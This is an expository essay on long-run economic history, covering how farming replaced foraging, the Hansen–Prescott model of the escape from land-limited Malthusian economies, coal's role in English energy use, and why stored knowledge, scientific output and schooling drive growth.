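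Suppose that farmers have filled the land and only a few foragers remain. The foragers' growth rate is then close to $\gamma_H - \delta_H K_F$, so they die out if

$$\gamma_H < \delta_H K_F.$$

The farmers' growth rate doesn't appear in this condition. It helps determine whether farmers can get started and how long the change takes, but whether they then displace the foragers depends on how many farmers the land can support. If land that supports 1,000 foragers supports 1,500 farmers, and contact with each 1,000 farmers reduces the forager population by 1 per cent a year, the foragers disappear unless they can grow by more than 1.5 per cent a year. Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues find the same threshold in their simulations.

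They then fit the model to radiocarbon dates from three regions of similar size. The table gives the average number of years from the start of contact.

| Region | Farmers outnumber foragers | Foragers disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern Iberia | 175 | 341 |
| Kyushu | 417 | 523 |
| Denmark | 458 | 735 |

These estimates rest on only 58 to 102 dates per region. Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues also considered only cases in which the farmers survive in the long run, so their model can describe how farmers replaced foragers but can't show that the replacement was inevitable.

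DNA from old skeletons is much better evidence of who the farmers were. Fu, Rudan and colleagues (2012) note in *Complete Mitochondrial Genomes Reveal Neolithic Expansion into Europe* that Europe's early farmers and its foragers had different maternal lineages, as one would expect if farmers had migrated from the Near East. Their 1,151 genomes from living Europeans indicate that the lineages typical of foragers expanded after the ice age and declined after farmers arrived, while those typical of farmers grew. In Denmark, ancient DNA points to a rapid influx of farmers around 4000 BC. On Kyushu, farmers came from Korea in several waves and had children with the local foragers.

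Other regions had less migration. Iosif Lazaridis and colleagues reported in 2016 that the first farmers of the Levant and of the Zagros Mountains in Iran were genetically very different, and that each group descended largely from local foragers. Farming must therefore have spread within the Near East partly as an idea. Eppie Jones and colleagues found in 2017 that people around the Baltic adopted pottery and then farming without much ancestry from Europe's early farmers. Some foragers clearly copied farming from their neighbors, but across most of Europe it spread more through migration.

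### Where foragers held out

In northern Europe, farming stopped spreading just south of Denmark around 5200 BC and hardly advanced for more than a thousand years. The foragers to the north were in contact with farmers, especially after about 4400 BC, but kept foraging. In the fitted model, Danish farmers lost somewhat more people through contact than Iberian farmers did, and some foragers remained at the end of more than half of the runs. The model doesn't explain why the Danish farmers' losses were higher.

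In other places, land that was poor for crops protected foragers. Rice farming spread slowly into southern Kyushu, probably because the soil was less suitable for irrigated fields. Elsewhere in Japan, some people returned to hunting and gathering during the first millennium BC. In Iberia, some of the last foragers seem to have withdrawn inland and into the mountains. The foragers of Wyoming and Colorado faced no pressure from farming neighbours for most of the period that Zahid and colleagues studied.

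The Sámi are a rare case with written records. Finnish peasants began settling in the Kemi region of Lapland at the end of the seventeenth century. By the end of the eighteenth, most of the local Sámi had become part of the farming population, except in Anár in the far north. The Sámi of northern Norway had meanwhile turned from hunting to large-scale reindeer herding, so they too gave up foraging, but for herds they could build up rather than for farming. On a radiocarbon curve, both histories would look like foragers disappearing, though many of the people and their descendants were still there.

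### Selection between groups

Individual choice doesn't easily explain why people would take up work that yielded less food per hour. Selection between groups, as in the competitive ratchet that Richerson and colleagues describe, can favor farming even if it isn't attractive, as long as farming groups spread faster or die out less often than others. *Spread of the cycles* estimates that selection through extinction alone takes about 500 years, and argues that selection can work faster when some societies spread faster than others. The replacement times for Iberia, Kyushu and Denmark are of the same order.

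This works only if farmers' children keep farming. Parents pass on fields, animals and skills, but people copy their society less faithfully than cells copy genes, and *Spread of the cycles* leaves open whether the process counts as natural selection. Population density probably did more than upbringing to keep people farming. Once a valley held more people than its wild food could support, most of them could not have gone back to foraging. Some people did go back where density stayed low, as in parts of Japan.

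The case for selection is good for much of Europe, where ancient DNA suggests that most later farmers descended from earlier farmers rather than from foragers who chose to switch. It is weak for the Near East, where local foragers became farmers before any farming group existed to outcompete them. Property, storage or scarce game may explain why those foragers began farming.

Selection can also act within a group. Among the Agta, settled mothers raised more children than mobile ones. If the daughters of settled mothers also tend to settle, farming becomes more common without any group displacing another. This is a smaller claim than competition between societies, and the evidence for it is more direct, though it comes from only one present-day people.

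All of this required farmers to have a higher limit on their numbers and to reach it quickly, but not to have a faster long-run growth rate. The idea that societies shift to whatever accumulates faster also requires that farmers could keep raising that limit. *Spread of the cycles* cites a comparison of pre-industrial societies that looked for Kremer's loop between people and techniques. The comparison found no evidence of the loop among foragers, but estimated a gain of about 0.25 among farmers. On the usual definition of gain, this means the loop eventually makes an initial improvement about a third larger. Farmers could thus build on an improvement in a way that foragers apparently couldn't, but a loop that weak dies out unless new improvements keep arriving from outside the loop.

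## How did economies escape the limit set by land?

*Culture and the Great Escape* describes two ways out of a Malthusian economy. Either population growth stops depending on income, or production comes to depend less on land. Birth rates eventually fell, but England's population was still growing very fast when wages began their long rise after 1800. England's escape must therefore have begun with production depending less on land.

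### Two ways to make the same good

Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, built the standard model of this escape. People in their economy can make a single good by two techniques. A family farm uses capital, labour and land, while a factory uses only capital and labour:

$$Y_M = A_M\,K_M^{\phi}\,L_M^{\mu}\,Z^{1-\phi-\mu}, \qquad Y_S = A_S\,K_S^{\theta}\,L_S^{1-\theta}.$$

Here $K$ is capital, $L$ is labour and $Z$ is land. The subscript $M$ stands for Malthus, and $S$ for Robert Solow, whose growth model has no land. Hansen and Prescott assume that labour earns 60 per cent of the income from either technique. Capital earns the other 40 per cent in the factory, but on the farm it earns 10 per cent and land earns 30.

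Both techniques improve at a steady rate, and anyone may open a factory at any time. Whether it pays depends on the wage $w$ and the rent of capital $r$, both measured in units of the good. A factory makes a profit if

$$A_S > \left(\frac{r}{\theta}\right)^{\theta}\left(\frac{w}{1-\theta}\right)^{1-\theta}.$$

The right-hand side is the least a factory could spend to make one unit of the good if $A_S$ were 1. Dividing it by $A_S$ gives the actual cost of a unit, which has to be less than 1 because the good sells for one unit of itself.

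As long as there are only farms, this bar stays at the same height. The economy is Malthusian, so wages return to their old level after each improvement in farming. Capital grows in step with population, so its rent doesn't change either. Progress in farming only increases the population, by about 0.3 per cent a year with the numbers Hansen and Prescott chose for England. But $A_S$ grows by about 1.2 per cent a year, so even a factory technique that started at a thousandth of the required productivity would reach it in about 580 years.

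The switch is therefore inevitable in the model as long as the factory technique improves at all, and it doesn't require an earlier change in laws, tastes or family life. "Inevitable" is Hansen and Prescott's own word, and they kept it in the article they published in 2002.

In the model, once factories become profitable, workers and capital move into them until they earn the same there as on farms. Farms never close completely, because land has no other use and its rent falls until it is worth farming. But within three generations farms employ less than 1 per cent of labour and capital. Landowners get 30 per cent of what farms produce, so when farms make a tenth of total output, land's share of income is 3 per cent, and it keeps falling towards zero. Income per person eventually doubles every 35 years.

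### Wages, rents and farmland

Hansen and Prescott test the first half of this account against English wages and rents. Wages were high after the Black Death, and rents rose and fell with population from 1450, when the rent series begins, to 1800. Both patterns fit. The average real wage in the second half of the eighteenth century was also no higher than in 1264.

Any model with a fixed amount of land would predict this, so the claim that land later mattered less needs its own evidence. British output per hour of work rose 22-fold between 1780 and 1989 while the population grew fivefold, which could hardly have happened if crowding had mattered as much as before. The most direct evidence is the value of American farmland, which fell from 88 per cent of a year's GDP in 1870 to 78 per cent in 1900, 37 in 1929, 20 in 1950 and 9 in 1990. Hansen and Prescott think it would have been below 5 per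 cent by 1990 without farm subsidies.

Factories may not have caused all of this decline. People spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer, and that alone would make farmland worth less relative to GDP. The figures also leave out the land under houses, shops and offices, which the model doesn't include. That land probably still matters to tenants in cities such as London and New York.

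### Why the switch came when it did

*Dynamic General Equilibrium Modeling of Long and Short-Run Historical Events* (Hansen, Ohanian and Ozturk, 2020) runs the model on English data from 1245 to 1845, in steps of 25 years. It uses the economic historian Gregory Clark's series for productivity on the land and adds plagues that killed a fifth of the population in each step from 1295 to 1445. Simulated incomes follow the rises and falls in English incomes quite well. In the first step after the switch, 31 per cent of capital and 12 per cent of labour move to factories. The share of capital in factories passes 95 per cent in 1870, and the share of labour does so in 1895.

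The starting date of 1745 is an assumption. Hansen and colleagues had no data on early factory productivity, so they chose values that made factories just productive enough to compete in that year. They can still study how the productivity factories needed to compete changed before then. It was very high around 1450, because productivity on the land was at its peak while plague had kept the population low. They conclude that factories could not have competed much earlier than they did, and that three centuries of stagnation on the land gave factories time to catch up.

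The first conclusion is reasonable, but one of the paper's own experiments undermines the second. When steady progress in farming replaced the stagnation after 1445 in the simulation, the switch still came in 1745. Population grew, crowding pushed incomes back down, and the threshold for the switch returned to its usual level.

The stagnation may also be partly due to a mistake in the data. Bouscasse and colleagues report that an error in Clark's 2010 series makes productivity appear to drop by about 22 per cent between 1540 and 1550. They estimate that productivity fell much less between 1450 and 1600.

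### Growth before the factories

The method assumes that if productivity doesn't change, a given population should always go with the same wage. In England that was roughly true until the early seventeenth century, when wages began to exceed what the old relation would suggest.

Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity growth was zero until about 1600, then 2 per cent a decade until 1800, and 5 per cent a decade between 1810 and 1860. The estimate of zero has a margin of error of about one percentage point either way, so it is compatible with Hansen and Prescott's assumption that farming progressed slowly, at 0.9 per cent a decade. The change around 1600 is harder to reconcile with their model. They meant to show that an economy could go from stagnation to growth without any break in its underlying trends, but Bouscasse and colleagues find a break some two centuries before the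 factories.

The estimates support the idea that land came to matter less. England's population and its number of machines grew very fast after 1760. If land had remained as important, it would have become very scarce and rents would have soared, but they rose only modestly. Bouscasse and colleagues infer from this that land's weight in production (the $\alpha$ of the Malthusian formula) fell from 0.54 to 0.29 by 1860. When they hold the weight constant, productivity appears to grow by 16 per cent a decade in the early nineteenth century, but more than two thirds of that apparent growth came from a reduced need for land. They acknowledge that the distinction between better technology and a reduced need for land depends on how detailed the model is, since someone had to invent the machines that needed less land.

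A smaller weight for land also makes it easier for wages to stay high while population grows. Productivity growth of 6 per cent a decade would eventually quadruple real wages if land's weight were 0.49, their pre-industrial estimate, and raise them 19-fold if it were 0.22, their estimate for 1860. Both estimates allow for changes in working days.

Economies escaped the limit set by land more slowly than in Hansen and Prescott's model. A century after the escape began, land had lost about half of its weight in the economy, while in the model farming had almost disappeared by that point.

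### What people eat

One reason may be that a one-good economy doesn't treat food as a separate good. This is the main objection to Hansen and Prescott in Yang and Zhu's *Modernization of Agriculture and Long-Term Growth* (2013). Suppose everyone has to eat one unit of food a year, and a farmer can grow 1.25 units. Then four fifths of the people must farm. Doubling the factories' productivity would give everyone more cloth, but just as many people would still have to farm.

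In Hansen and Prescott's model, factories are certain to take over only because their output is a perfect substitute for farm output. Hansen and Prescott note that if farms and factories made different goods, the outcome would depend on what people wanted to buy.

Yang and Zhu argue that economies escaped the limit set by land through changes in farming. As industry improves, its products become cheaper relative to food, until farmers find it worthwhile to buy machinery and, later, fertilizer. From then on, progress in industry also raises output per farmer, and people can leave farming. The English record fits this sequence. The price of industrial goods relative to farm goods fell for more than a century, reached a low in the 1820s, and then levelled off, as expected while farmers are adopting machinery. Hardly any farms owned machines in 1800, but many acquired them in the decades after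 1820.

The difference between food and other goods also affects the claim that living standards before 1800 were flat. Morris (2022), in *Prosperity in the Very Long Run*, points out that Malthus was writing about food and expected manufactured goods to increase with demand. Diets were typically no better in 1500 than in 4000 BC, but Morris estimates from excavated houses that people's other possessions roughly tripled. Hansen and Prescott would have missed much of such a gain, because food makes up 80 per cent of the price index they use for real wages. But tripling over 5,500 years is growth of 0.02 per cent a year, so calling it zero is a small error by modern standards.

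### Coal in place of woodland

Hansen and Prescott's formulas don't include energy, so they don't explain how factories could manage with so little land. The historian E. A. Wrigley credited coal. In a summary for the economics website VoxEU, he explains that before the Industrial Revolution nearly all useful energy came from plants, which capture less than 0.5 per cent of the sunlight that reaches them. Food and fodder powered people and draught animals, and wood provided heat. Metal production also depended on land, because smelters burned charcoal, which is made from wood. Landowners therefore had to give up grain to produce more wool, and needed more woodland to produce more iron.

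The table gives Wrigley's estimates of yearly energy use in England and Wales, in petajoules (a petajoule is roughly the heat from burning 34,000 tons of coal).

| Decade | People and animals | Firewood | Wind and water | Coal | Coal's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1560s | 36 | 21 | 1 | 7 | 11% |
| 1700s | 60 | 22 | 2 | 84 | 50% |
| 1750s | 63 | 23 | 4 | 141 | 61% |
| 1800s | 76 | 19 | 14 | 409 | 79% |
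| 1850s | 118 | 2 | 26 | 1,689 | 92% |

These figures are a good historical example of a small, fast-growing source overtaking a large, slow-growing one. Over the whole period, coal use grew by about 1.9 per cent a year and all other energy use by about 0.3 per cent. At these rates, the formula for two bases that add up predicts that coal would overtake all other energy about 135 years after the 1560s, which is close to 1700, when coal did supply half the total.

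Steam engines had little to do with the early part of this rise. Soft Machines' *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels* points out that coal overtook firewood in the seventeenth century, when people used it only for heat. It could easily replace wood under a salt pan or dye vat, or in a domestic fireplace. Iron smelters took many decades longer to switch because impurities in the coal spoiled the metal. The economy still depended on muscle for mechanical work, which coal couldn't do until engineers had developed a steam engine that worked well enough.

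This early start complicates the estimates of Bouscasse and colleagues, who hold land's weight constant before 1760 because their capital figures begin that year. If coal was already reducing the need for woodland in the 1650s, some of the productivity growth they find after 1600 may have been an earlier stage of the escape from the limit set by land.

England and Wales would have needed nearly 80 times as much firewood as they burned in the 1560s to replace the coal they burned in the 1850s. Energy Skeptic's blog post *From wood to fossil fueled civilizations* gives an estimate that 2 million acres of forest yield as much heat each year as a million tons of coal. At that rate, the roughly 58 million tons burned each year in the 1850s gave as much heat as about 115 million acres of forest, three times the area of England and Wales. Estimates of how much wood an acre yields vary widely, but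 even forest twice as productive would have had to cover one and a half times that area of England and Wales. Wrigley calculates that making enough charcoal for the iron industry alone in the mid-nineteenth century would have required covering all of Britain with trees.

### Is burning coal accumulation?

Coal holds energy that plants stored over millions of years. Miners could not replenish it, so Victorian Britain had less left with every ton it burned.

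The British accumulated capital, such as mines, engines, canals and railways, along with the skill to run them. Coal let them keep adding to this capital without running short of land, for as long as the supply lasted. The new base of the economy was therefore machines rather than coal.

Growing use makes that time much shorter. A reserve that would last a thousand years at the present rate of use lasts only about 160 years if use grows by 1.9 per cent a year. Campop (2024), a Cambridge website on population history, describes a brief but heated debate in 1860s Britain over whether the country was running out of coal.

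Britain has since replaced nearly all of its coal, at first mostly with oil and gas, which are also stocks that people can only run down. Wrigley considered it an open question whether the gains from fossil fuels would last. Factories can make more solar panels, however, so people can build up the energy supply itself. A typical panel captures around 20 per cent of the sunlight that falls on it, and panels still need land, but far less than trees do.

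### Dear labour and cheap fuel

Other countries had coal too, but the British were the first to build so many machines that used it. Allen (2013), in *The High Wage Economy and the Industrial Revolution*, attributes this to prices. Compared with other countries, Britain had unusually high wages and unusually cheap fuel. Machines that saved labour and burned coal were therefore worth inventing in Britain when they weren't elsewhere.

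A hypothetical spinning machine that costs 300 pence a year and saves 50 days of hand spinning pays for itself if spinners earn more than 6 pence a day. Where they earn 4 pence, nobody has a reason to spend years developing it, even if the idea is obvious. Allen argues that women's wages in England rose around 1700, and that this made spinning machinery much more profitable.

Spinning is hard to reconcile with the theory, though. In *Spinning the industrial revolution*, Humphries and Schneider collected evidence on the pay and output of women and children who spun by hand between the late sixteenth and early nineteenth centuries, and found no high-wage economy among these spinners. Allen replied that much of their evidence on output came from schools and charities, which had chosen their spinners because they were unproductive. Humphries and Schneider call this reply ahistorical in *Wages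 at the wheel*.

The dispute is hard to settle because a mill owner cares about the cost of a pound of yarn, not the daily wage. A slow, badly paid spinner can cost more per pound than a fast, well-paid one. So the argument depends on how much an ordinary spinner produced in a day, and the two sides disagree about which spinners were ordinary. Even if Humphries and Schneider are right, cheap coal could still have favoured machines that used heat, such as steam engines and coke furnaces. Bouscasse and colleagues find Allen's theory useful for explaining why technology came to need so little land, but they date the start of growth well before the inventions the theory covers.

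In Hansen and Prescott's model, a higher wage delays the switch to factories, if nothing else changes, because it makes them more expensive to run. In Allen's theory, a higher wage makes machines more attractive. The effects differ because Hansen and Prescott's factory saves land, while Allen's spinning machine saves labour. After the Black Death, England had expensive labour and cheap land, but no wave of industrial machines followed. Expensive labour was evidently not enough without cheap fuel and the knowledge of how to use it.

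### How inevitable was it?

Hansen and Prescott's proof that the switch must come assumes that the factory technique improves for centuries before anyone uses it. If people learn to build better machines mainly by building and using them, $A_S$ could stay below the level needed for the switch indefinitely. This seems to me the weakest point of the argument, since the model includes no cause for the improvement.

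The proof also needs population growth to cancel every gain in farming. Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke (2023), in *On the Transition to Sustained Growth*, derive the condition for a switch when this doesn't happen. In their simpler model, which leaves out capital, it is

$$g_S > (1-\alpha)\,g_M - \alpha\,g_P,$$

where $g_S$ and $g_M$ are the growth rates of workers' effectiveness in factories and on farms, and $g_P$ is population growth. The right-hand side is the growth of income per person in a purely farming economy. With a stable population, a land weight of 0.3 and 2 per cent yearly progress on farms, factories would have to improve by more than 1.4 per cent a year, and merely improving would not be enough.

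Workers whose livelihoods the machines threatened also resisted them. Between 1811 and 1816 English textile workers known as Luddites smashed stocking frames and power looms, and in 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. In 1830 farm labourers across southern England destroyed threshing machines. The government sided with the owners both times, but another government might not have.

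Suppose that factories lost half of their output to taxes, bans or sabotage. In the model, the technique would then need about 58 more years to become worth adopting at Hansen and Prescott's rate of improvement, or about 180 at the slower rate that Hansen and colleagues assume for the period after 1745. A fixed obstacle can therefore only postpone the switch, although a delay of 180 years would outlast everyone alive when it began. To prevent the switch, opponents would have to stop the technique from improving or keep adding to the obstacle.

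Hansen and Prescott concede much of this. Their model leaves out institutions that might block new techniques, and they write that policy can affect "when (if ever)" an industrial revolution happens. They suggest that institutions and policies may explain why the revolution began in England rather than China, which may have had more useful knowledge.

Countries that industrialized late are the best evidence for this concession. Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke estimate when each country began to switch by assuming that the share of workers in farming has fallen at a constant rate since then. If 5 per cent of workers farm today and the share has been falling by 3 per cent a year, the fall began about a century ago. Their estimates are 1812 for the United Kingdom, 1874 for Japan, 1875 for the United States, 1965 for India and 1977 for China.

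The dates are rough. Germany's is 1908, when the country was already a leading industrial power, and Bouscasse and colleagues cite research showing that the share of English workers in farming had been falling since about 1600. Even an error of a century would leave a long gap between Britain and India. By India's date, factory techniques had improved enormously and British firms had been exporting machinery for generations, so the delay can't have been because no one had invented a profitable factory. Japan's date comes just after the Meiji Restoration of 1868, which brought in a government determined to industrialize the country.

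In eight countries, including Angola, Ecuador and Uruguay, the share of workers in farming instead rose between 1991 and 2022. Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke had to leave these countries out because their method would have placed the start of the switch in the future.

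## Why does stored knowledge accumulate faster than genes or land?

Hansen and Prescott assume that factory techniques improve year after year, but their model includes no cause for the improvement. A technique can keep improving for centuries only if each generation keeps what earlier ones learned and adds to it. Unlike land, know-how can be copied, and it accumulates faster when people store it in a form that is easier to copy.

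### From genes to journals

Genes are the oldest store, and children inherit them with very few errors, but a useful new gene spreads slowly. If one in 20,000 copies of a gene is a new variant whose carriers have 1 per cent more children than other people, the variant will take about 1,450 generations, or 36,000 years, to make up 99 per cent of copies. This estimate uses the same formula that describes a population filling its territory. About 98 per cent of such variants die out by chance while they are still rare.

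Imitation can be much faster. Perreault (2012) gives two reasons in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*: people learn from neighbours and friends as well as parents, and they can change a technique on purpose, while mutations are random. If one person in 20,000 knows a useful trick, and the number who know it initially grows by 50 per cent a year, the same formula gives 36 years instead of 36,000.

Know-how stored only in people's heads is easy to lose and hard to rediscover. In 1854 a party of 27 Americans tried to cross the isthmus of Panama, ignoring the advice of the local Cuna people. They were experienced frontiersmen, but they couldn't make the spears, hooks and canoes that the Cuna used every day, and six of them died. Henrich (2023), in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, uses the case to argue that even foragers depend on knowledge that no one could work out alone. People often don't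 know why such knowledge works. Cooks in parts of the Americas add wood ash to maize, which releases niacin and prevents pellagra, a serious disease, but they told interviewers it was just their custom.

Writing lets people learn from someone who died centuries ago, and print makes copies cheap. But some skills take hands-on practice with experts. *What Makes Us Smart?* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) cites research showing that, for this reason, countries can't enter a new industry unless they already have related ones. Schools help because a teacher can correct thirty pupils at once, but every child has to start from the beginning.

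| Store | Copying | Losses | Time per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes | From parents to children | Few errors, but most useful new variants die out | About 25 years |
| Imitation | From anyone a learner can watch | Fine detail, and whole skills if few people have them | Days to years |
| Writing and print | By scribes, then presses | Little of the wording, but much of the practical skill | Months by hand, days by press |
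| Schooling | From one teacher to a class | Everything a person has learned, at death | 10 to 15 years |
| Science | Through publication, with checks by other researchers | Unpublished and unread results | Months to years |

Knowledge that can be copied quickly doesn't always accumulate quickly. Japanese smiths made swords in essentially the same way for nearly 700 years. Stone handaxes changed much more slowly than the tools that replaced them between 300,000 and 200,000 years ago. *The acheulean handaxe* uses this slow change to question whether handaxe makers relied on learning alone. *Game-Changing Innovations* describes long periods of little change between short bursts of new tools in the archaeological record, and says that people sometimes lost a large part of their culture.

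### Arrowheads and finches

Perreault tested the common assumption that culture changes faster than bodies do. He collected 573 rates of change in objects that archaeologists had measured, such as the length of arrowheads, the thickness of pots and the depth of pit houses, mostly from North America. He compared these with 503 rates of change in the bodies of living and fossil animals. For both he used

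$$\text{rate} = \frac{\left|\ln x_2 - \ln x_1\right|}{\Delta t},$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the average size at the start and end, and $\Delta t$ is the time between them in millions of years.

The simple averages are misleading because both kinds of rate look lower over longer periods, since a trait that grows and then shrinks shows little net change. Perreault therefore fitted a line to each group and compared the two over equal periods. Over about a month, objects and bodies both change by about 1 per cent. The typical change for objects is 2.2 per cent over a year and 42 per cent over a thousand years, compared with 1.4 per cent and 6 per cent for bodies.

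The gap is probably larger than this, because the sample may miss the fastest cultural changes. When objects in one place change suddenly, archaeologists often can't tell whether the residents changed their habits or newcomers replaced them. The fastest biological rates also come from species that live for only months. When Perreault measured change per generation, counting a human generation as 20 years, culture changed faster than biology over every period.

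But Perreault measured change, which can happen without accumulation. A potter may make pots with thicker walls than her grandmother did without knowing more. Perreault also doubts whether the result extends to social norms, political institutions or information technology. The result is good evidence that culture can keep up with a changing climate better than genes can, but only indirect evidence that knowledge accumulates.

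His result also implies that some of the apparent speeding-up of technology over prehistory may come from the way archaeologists measure it. They can usually date recent objects more precisely than ancient ones, so they measure recent change over shorter periods, which makes it look faster.

### How many people one can learn from

Henrich argues that larger and better connected populations learn faster. They have more people who might find an improvement, and more people who remember a rare skill. In a model he published in 2004, learners try to copy the most skilled person they know. Most fall short, but a few do better by luck or insight, and the next generation copies them. The change in average skill per generation is

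$$\Delta z = v\,(\ln N + 0.577) - \ell,$$

where $N$ is the number of learners, $\ell$ is how far a typical learner falls short, and $v$ measures how much learners' results vary.

If $\ell$ is eight times $v$, a population needs about 1,700 learners just to keep a skill from declining. If better teaching halves the loss, about 31 are enough. Better copying can thus do as much for a society's knowledge as a roughly 55-fold increase in population. Population also matters less in this model than in Kremer's, because each doubling of $N$ adds a fixed amount to the yearly gain instead of doubling the rate of progress.

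*Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* notes that researchers have used such models to explain why people in Tasmania lost part of their culture after the sea rose at the end of the ice age and cut them off from Australia.

Experiments support the mechanism. In one set, participants learned to tie climbing knots or edit a picture, then taught the next "generation". The groups were the same size, but learners in some could study more teachers. By the last generation, the worst performer in these well-connected groups was better than the best in the others. Outside the laboratory, Henrich and Muthukrishna report that patents per person doubled in American counties in the two decades after a railway arrived. Railways also brought trade and investors, so shared ideas may not explain the whole increase.

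More contact can sometimes slow the accumulation of knowledge, because if everyone quickly copies the best current design, nobody spends years on an alternative that might eventually beat it. In 1900, over a third of the cars made in the United States were electric. Then Ford's cheap Model T spread so widely that electric cars largely disappeared from American roads for a century.

Evidence from real populations supports the theory much less. *Expanding the causal menu* cites a review by the archaeologist Mark Collard and colleagues in which more than two thirds of the tests failed to support the effect of population size. Among foragers, the risk of running out of food predicted the complexity of toolkits better than population size did, perhaps because people make more elaborate tools where failure is dangerous. However, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing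 Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that larger populations did have more varied and complex tools among 40 groups of farmers and herders.

These results fit the earlier finding that the loop between people and techniques appears among farmers but not among foragers. They may also reflect a measurement problem. The theory is about everyone a person can learn from, and for mobile foragers that could include many people outside the group an anthropologist counted.

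### Counting papers

Researchers can measure additions to scientific knowledge by counting papers, and the historian Derek de Solla Price was among the first to do so. In *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science* (1951), he found that the total number of physics papers grew exponentially between the world wars, and that exponential growth in science typically meant doubling every ten or eleven years. The total number of papers on determinants and matrices doubled every 11.8 years from 1760 to 1880, after which mathematicians added roughly the same number each year. Price suggested that new researchers stop flocking to a field once the frontier has moved elsewhere. Science as a whole can therefore keep growing exponentially only if new fields keep opening.

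Price later estimated that the number of journals doubles every 10 to 15 years. He knew this couldn't last, as Pendlebury notes in *Science's Go-Go Growth*. The pace may also be a little too fast for the whole period. According to the foreword to his *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, science grew by a factor of about 100,000 in three centuries, or one doubling every 18 years.

The best recent count agrees with the slower figure. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, combined four databases of publications and found that the total had grown by 4.1 per cent a year, doubling every 17.3 years. The rate varied a good deal:

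| Period | Growth per year (%) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87 | 24.5 |
| 1815–1881 | 5.62 | 12.6 |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78 | 18.7 |
| 1952–2018 | 5.08 | 14.0 |

The levelling-off that Price expected had not begun by 2018. Estimates of the growth rate depend heavily on the method. In an earlier paper also called *Growth rates of modern science*, Bornmann and Mutz (2014) counted works that later papers cited, which leaves out uncited work, and found growth of 8 to 9 per cent a year since the period between the world wars.

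Science has grown faster than the economy. British publications grew by 4.97 per cent a year, while British GDP grew by 3.05 per cent. Bornmann and colleagues didn't adjust GDP for inflation, so the real gap is wider. World output also grew more slowly than publications, at about 3.7 per cent a year between 2000 and 2019.

The gap between growth in scientific papers and growth in productivity is much greater. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that English productivity grew by 2 per cent a decade in the eighteenth century. The world's stock of scientific papers grew by about 33 per cent a decade over the same period. In the early and middle nineteenth century, the figures were roughly 5 per cent for productivity and 73 per cent for papers. Either most papers had little to do with production, or producers needed many more of them for each small gain. Counts of papers therefore exaggerate how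 fast useful knowledge grows.

Science grew mainly because more people took it up. Bornmann and colleagues cite a study of over 40,000 scientists which found that, after allowing for co-authors, individual researchers don't publish more than they used to. The growing number of scientists also explains Price's remark that 80 to 90 per cent of all scientists who ever lived are alive now. If the number of scientists doubles every 15 years and they live for 45 years after starting work, seven eighths of all scientists who ever lived are alive at any given time.

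### Ideas that nobody uses up

Economists explain the special role of knowledge by its nonrivalry, which means that any number of people can use it at once. Two farmers can't use the same tractor in different fields at the same time, but a million farmers can use the same method of crop rotation as easily as one can. In 1990 the economist Paul Romer based a theory of economic growth on this property.

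Suppose output per worker is $A\,k^{1/3}$, where $k$ is the number of machines per worker and $A$ is the level of technology. People save a fifth of output to buy machines, and 5 per cent of machines wear out each year.

1. With $A$ at 1, machines accumulate until there are 8 per worker. Output per worker is then 2, and the 0.4 that people save just replaces the 0.4 machines that wear out. Growth stops.
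2. Someone discovers a method that doubles $A$. Output per worker rises to 4 at once.
3. People now save more than they need for replacements. They add machines until output per worker reaches about 5.7, and growth stops again.

New ideas can keep incomes rising, but machines alone can't, because each additional machine per worker adds less than the one before. A country with ten times as many workers would need ten times as many machines to produce the same output per worker, but it would still need to discover the method only once. Skills are like machines in this respect, because each new worker has to acquire them separately.

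Nonrivalry also makes ideas hard to sell. If anyone could copy a new drug as soon as it appeared, competition would push its price down to the cost of making it, and the inventor would never recover the cost of research. Firms therefore pay for research only if patents, secrecy or a head start give them some protection. In Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's theory of growth, innovators make monopoly profits until a better product replaces theirs. Growth continues because firms keep trying to displace each other.

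### Fewer children with more schooling

Oded Galor thinks invention is only part of the explanation. In the theory he developed with David Weil, Omer Moav and others, the decisive change was in what parents did for their children. Galor (2026), in *Engines of Growth and Inequality in the Wealth of Nations*, restates it:

1. For most of history, people and techniques increased together in a Malthusian economy.
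2. Technical progress eventually became fast enough that educated workers had a clear advantage, because they could cope with new methods.
3. Parents began to spend more on schooling. For a time population also kept growing, but more slowly than technology, so incomes rose modestly.
4. As skills became still more valuable, parents had fewer children in order to educate each one better.
5. Population growth no longer absorbed the gains, and the better-educated workforce sped up technical progress further.

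A simple version of the parents' choice is

$$\text{children} = \frac{\text{time spent on children}}{\tau + e},$$

where $\tau$ is the time it takes to bring up one child and $e$ is the time that goes into the child's education. Say a couple spends 40 per cent of its time on children and each child takes 8 per cent. Without schooling, the couple can raise five. If educating each child takes another 8 per cent, it can raise only two or three.

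When machines were scarce, building more of them was the main way to raise output. As they became plentiful, firms ran short of people with the skills to use them. Galor and Moav argued in 2006 that this shortage gave factory owners a reason to support public schools. Human capital replaced physical capital as the main source of growth because the two are complements, and human capital had grown more slowly and was now limiting output.

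Galor cites evidence from seven countries, including England, China and Nigeria, that families had fewer children so they could give each one more schooling. France is a harder case for the theory, since births there began to fall in the eighteenth century, before factories or mass schooling could have had much effect. Changes in religion or custom may have mattered as well.

The 2026 paper is partly a reply to the Nobel committee, which awarded the 2025 economics prize to Aghion, Howitt and the historian Joel Mokyr for explaining innovation-driven growth. In Mokyr's account, European technology began to improve continuously when scientists' knowledge of nature became more closely connected to craftsmen's knowledge of how to make things. Earlier inventors had often found something that worked without knowing why, which made it hard to improve. Britain also had skilled mechanics who could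 build new designs, and institutions that made it harder for established interests to block new technology.

Galor accepts that innovation drives growth in the most advanced economies. But he argues that it doesn't explain why most countries started growing so late, or why great inventions before the industrial era failed to raise living standards for long. Countries such as India industrialized late even though profitable factories had long existed elsewhere, which supports his point about the delay.

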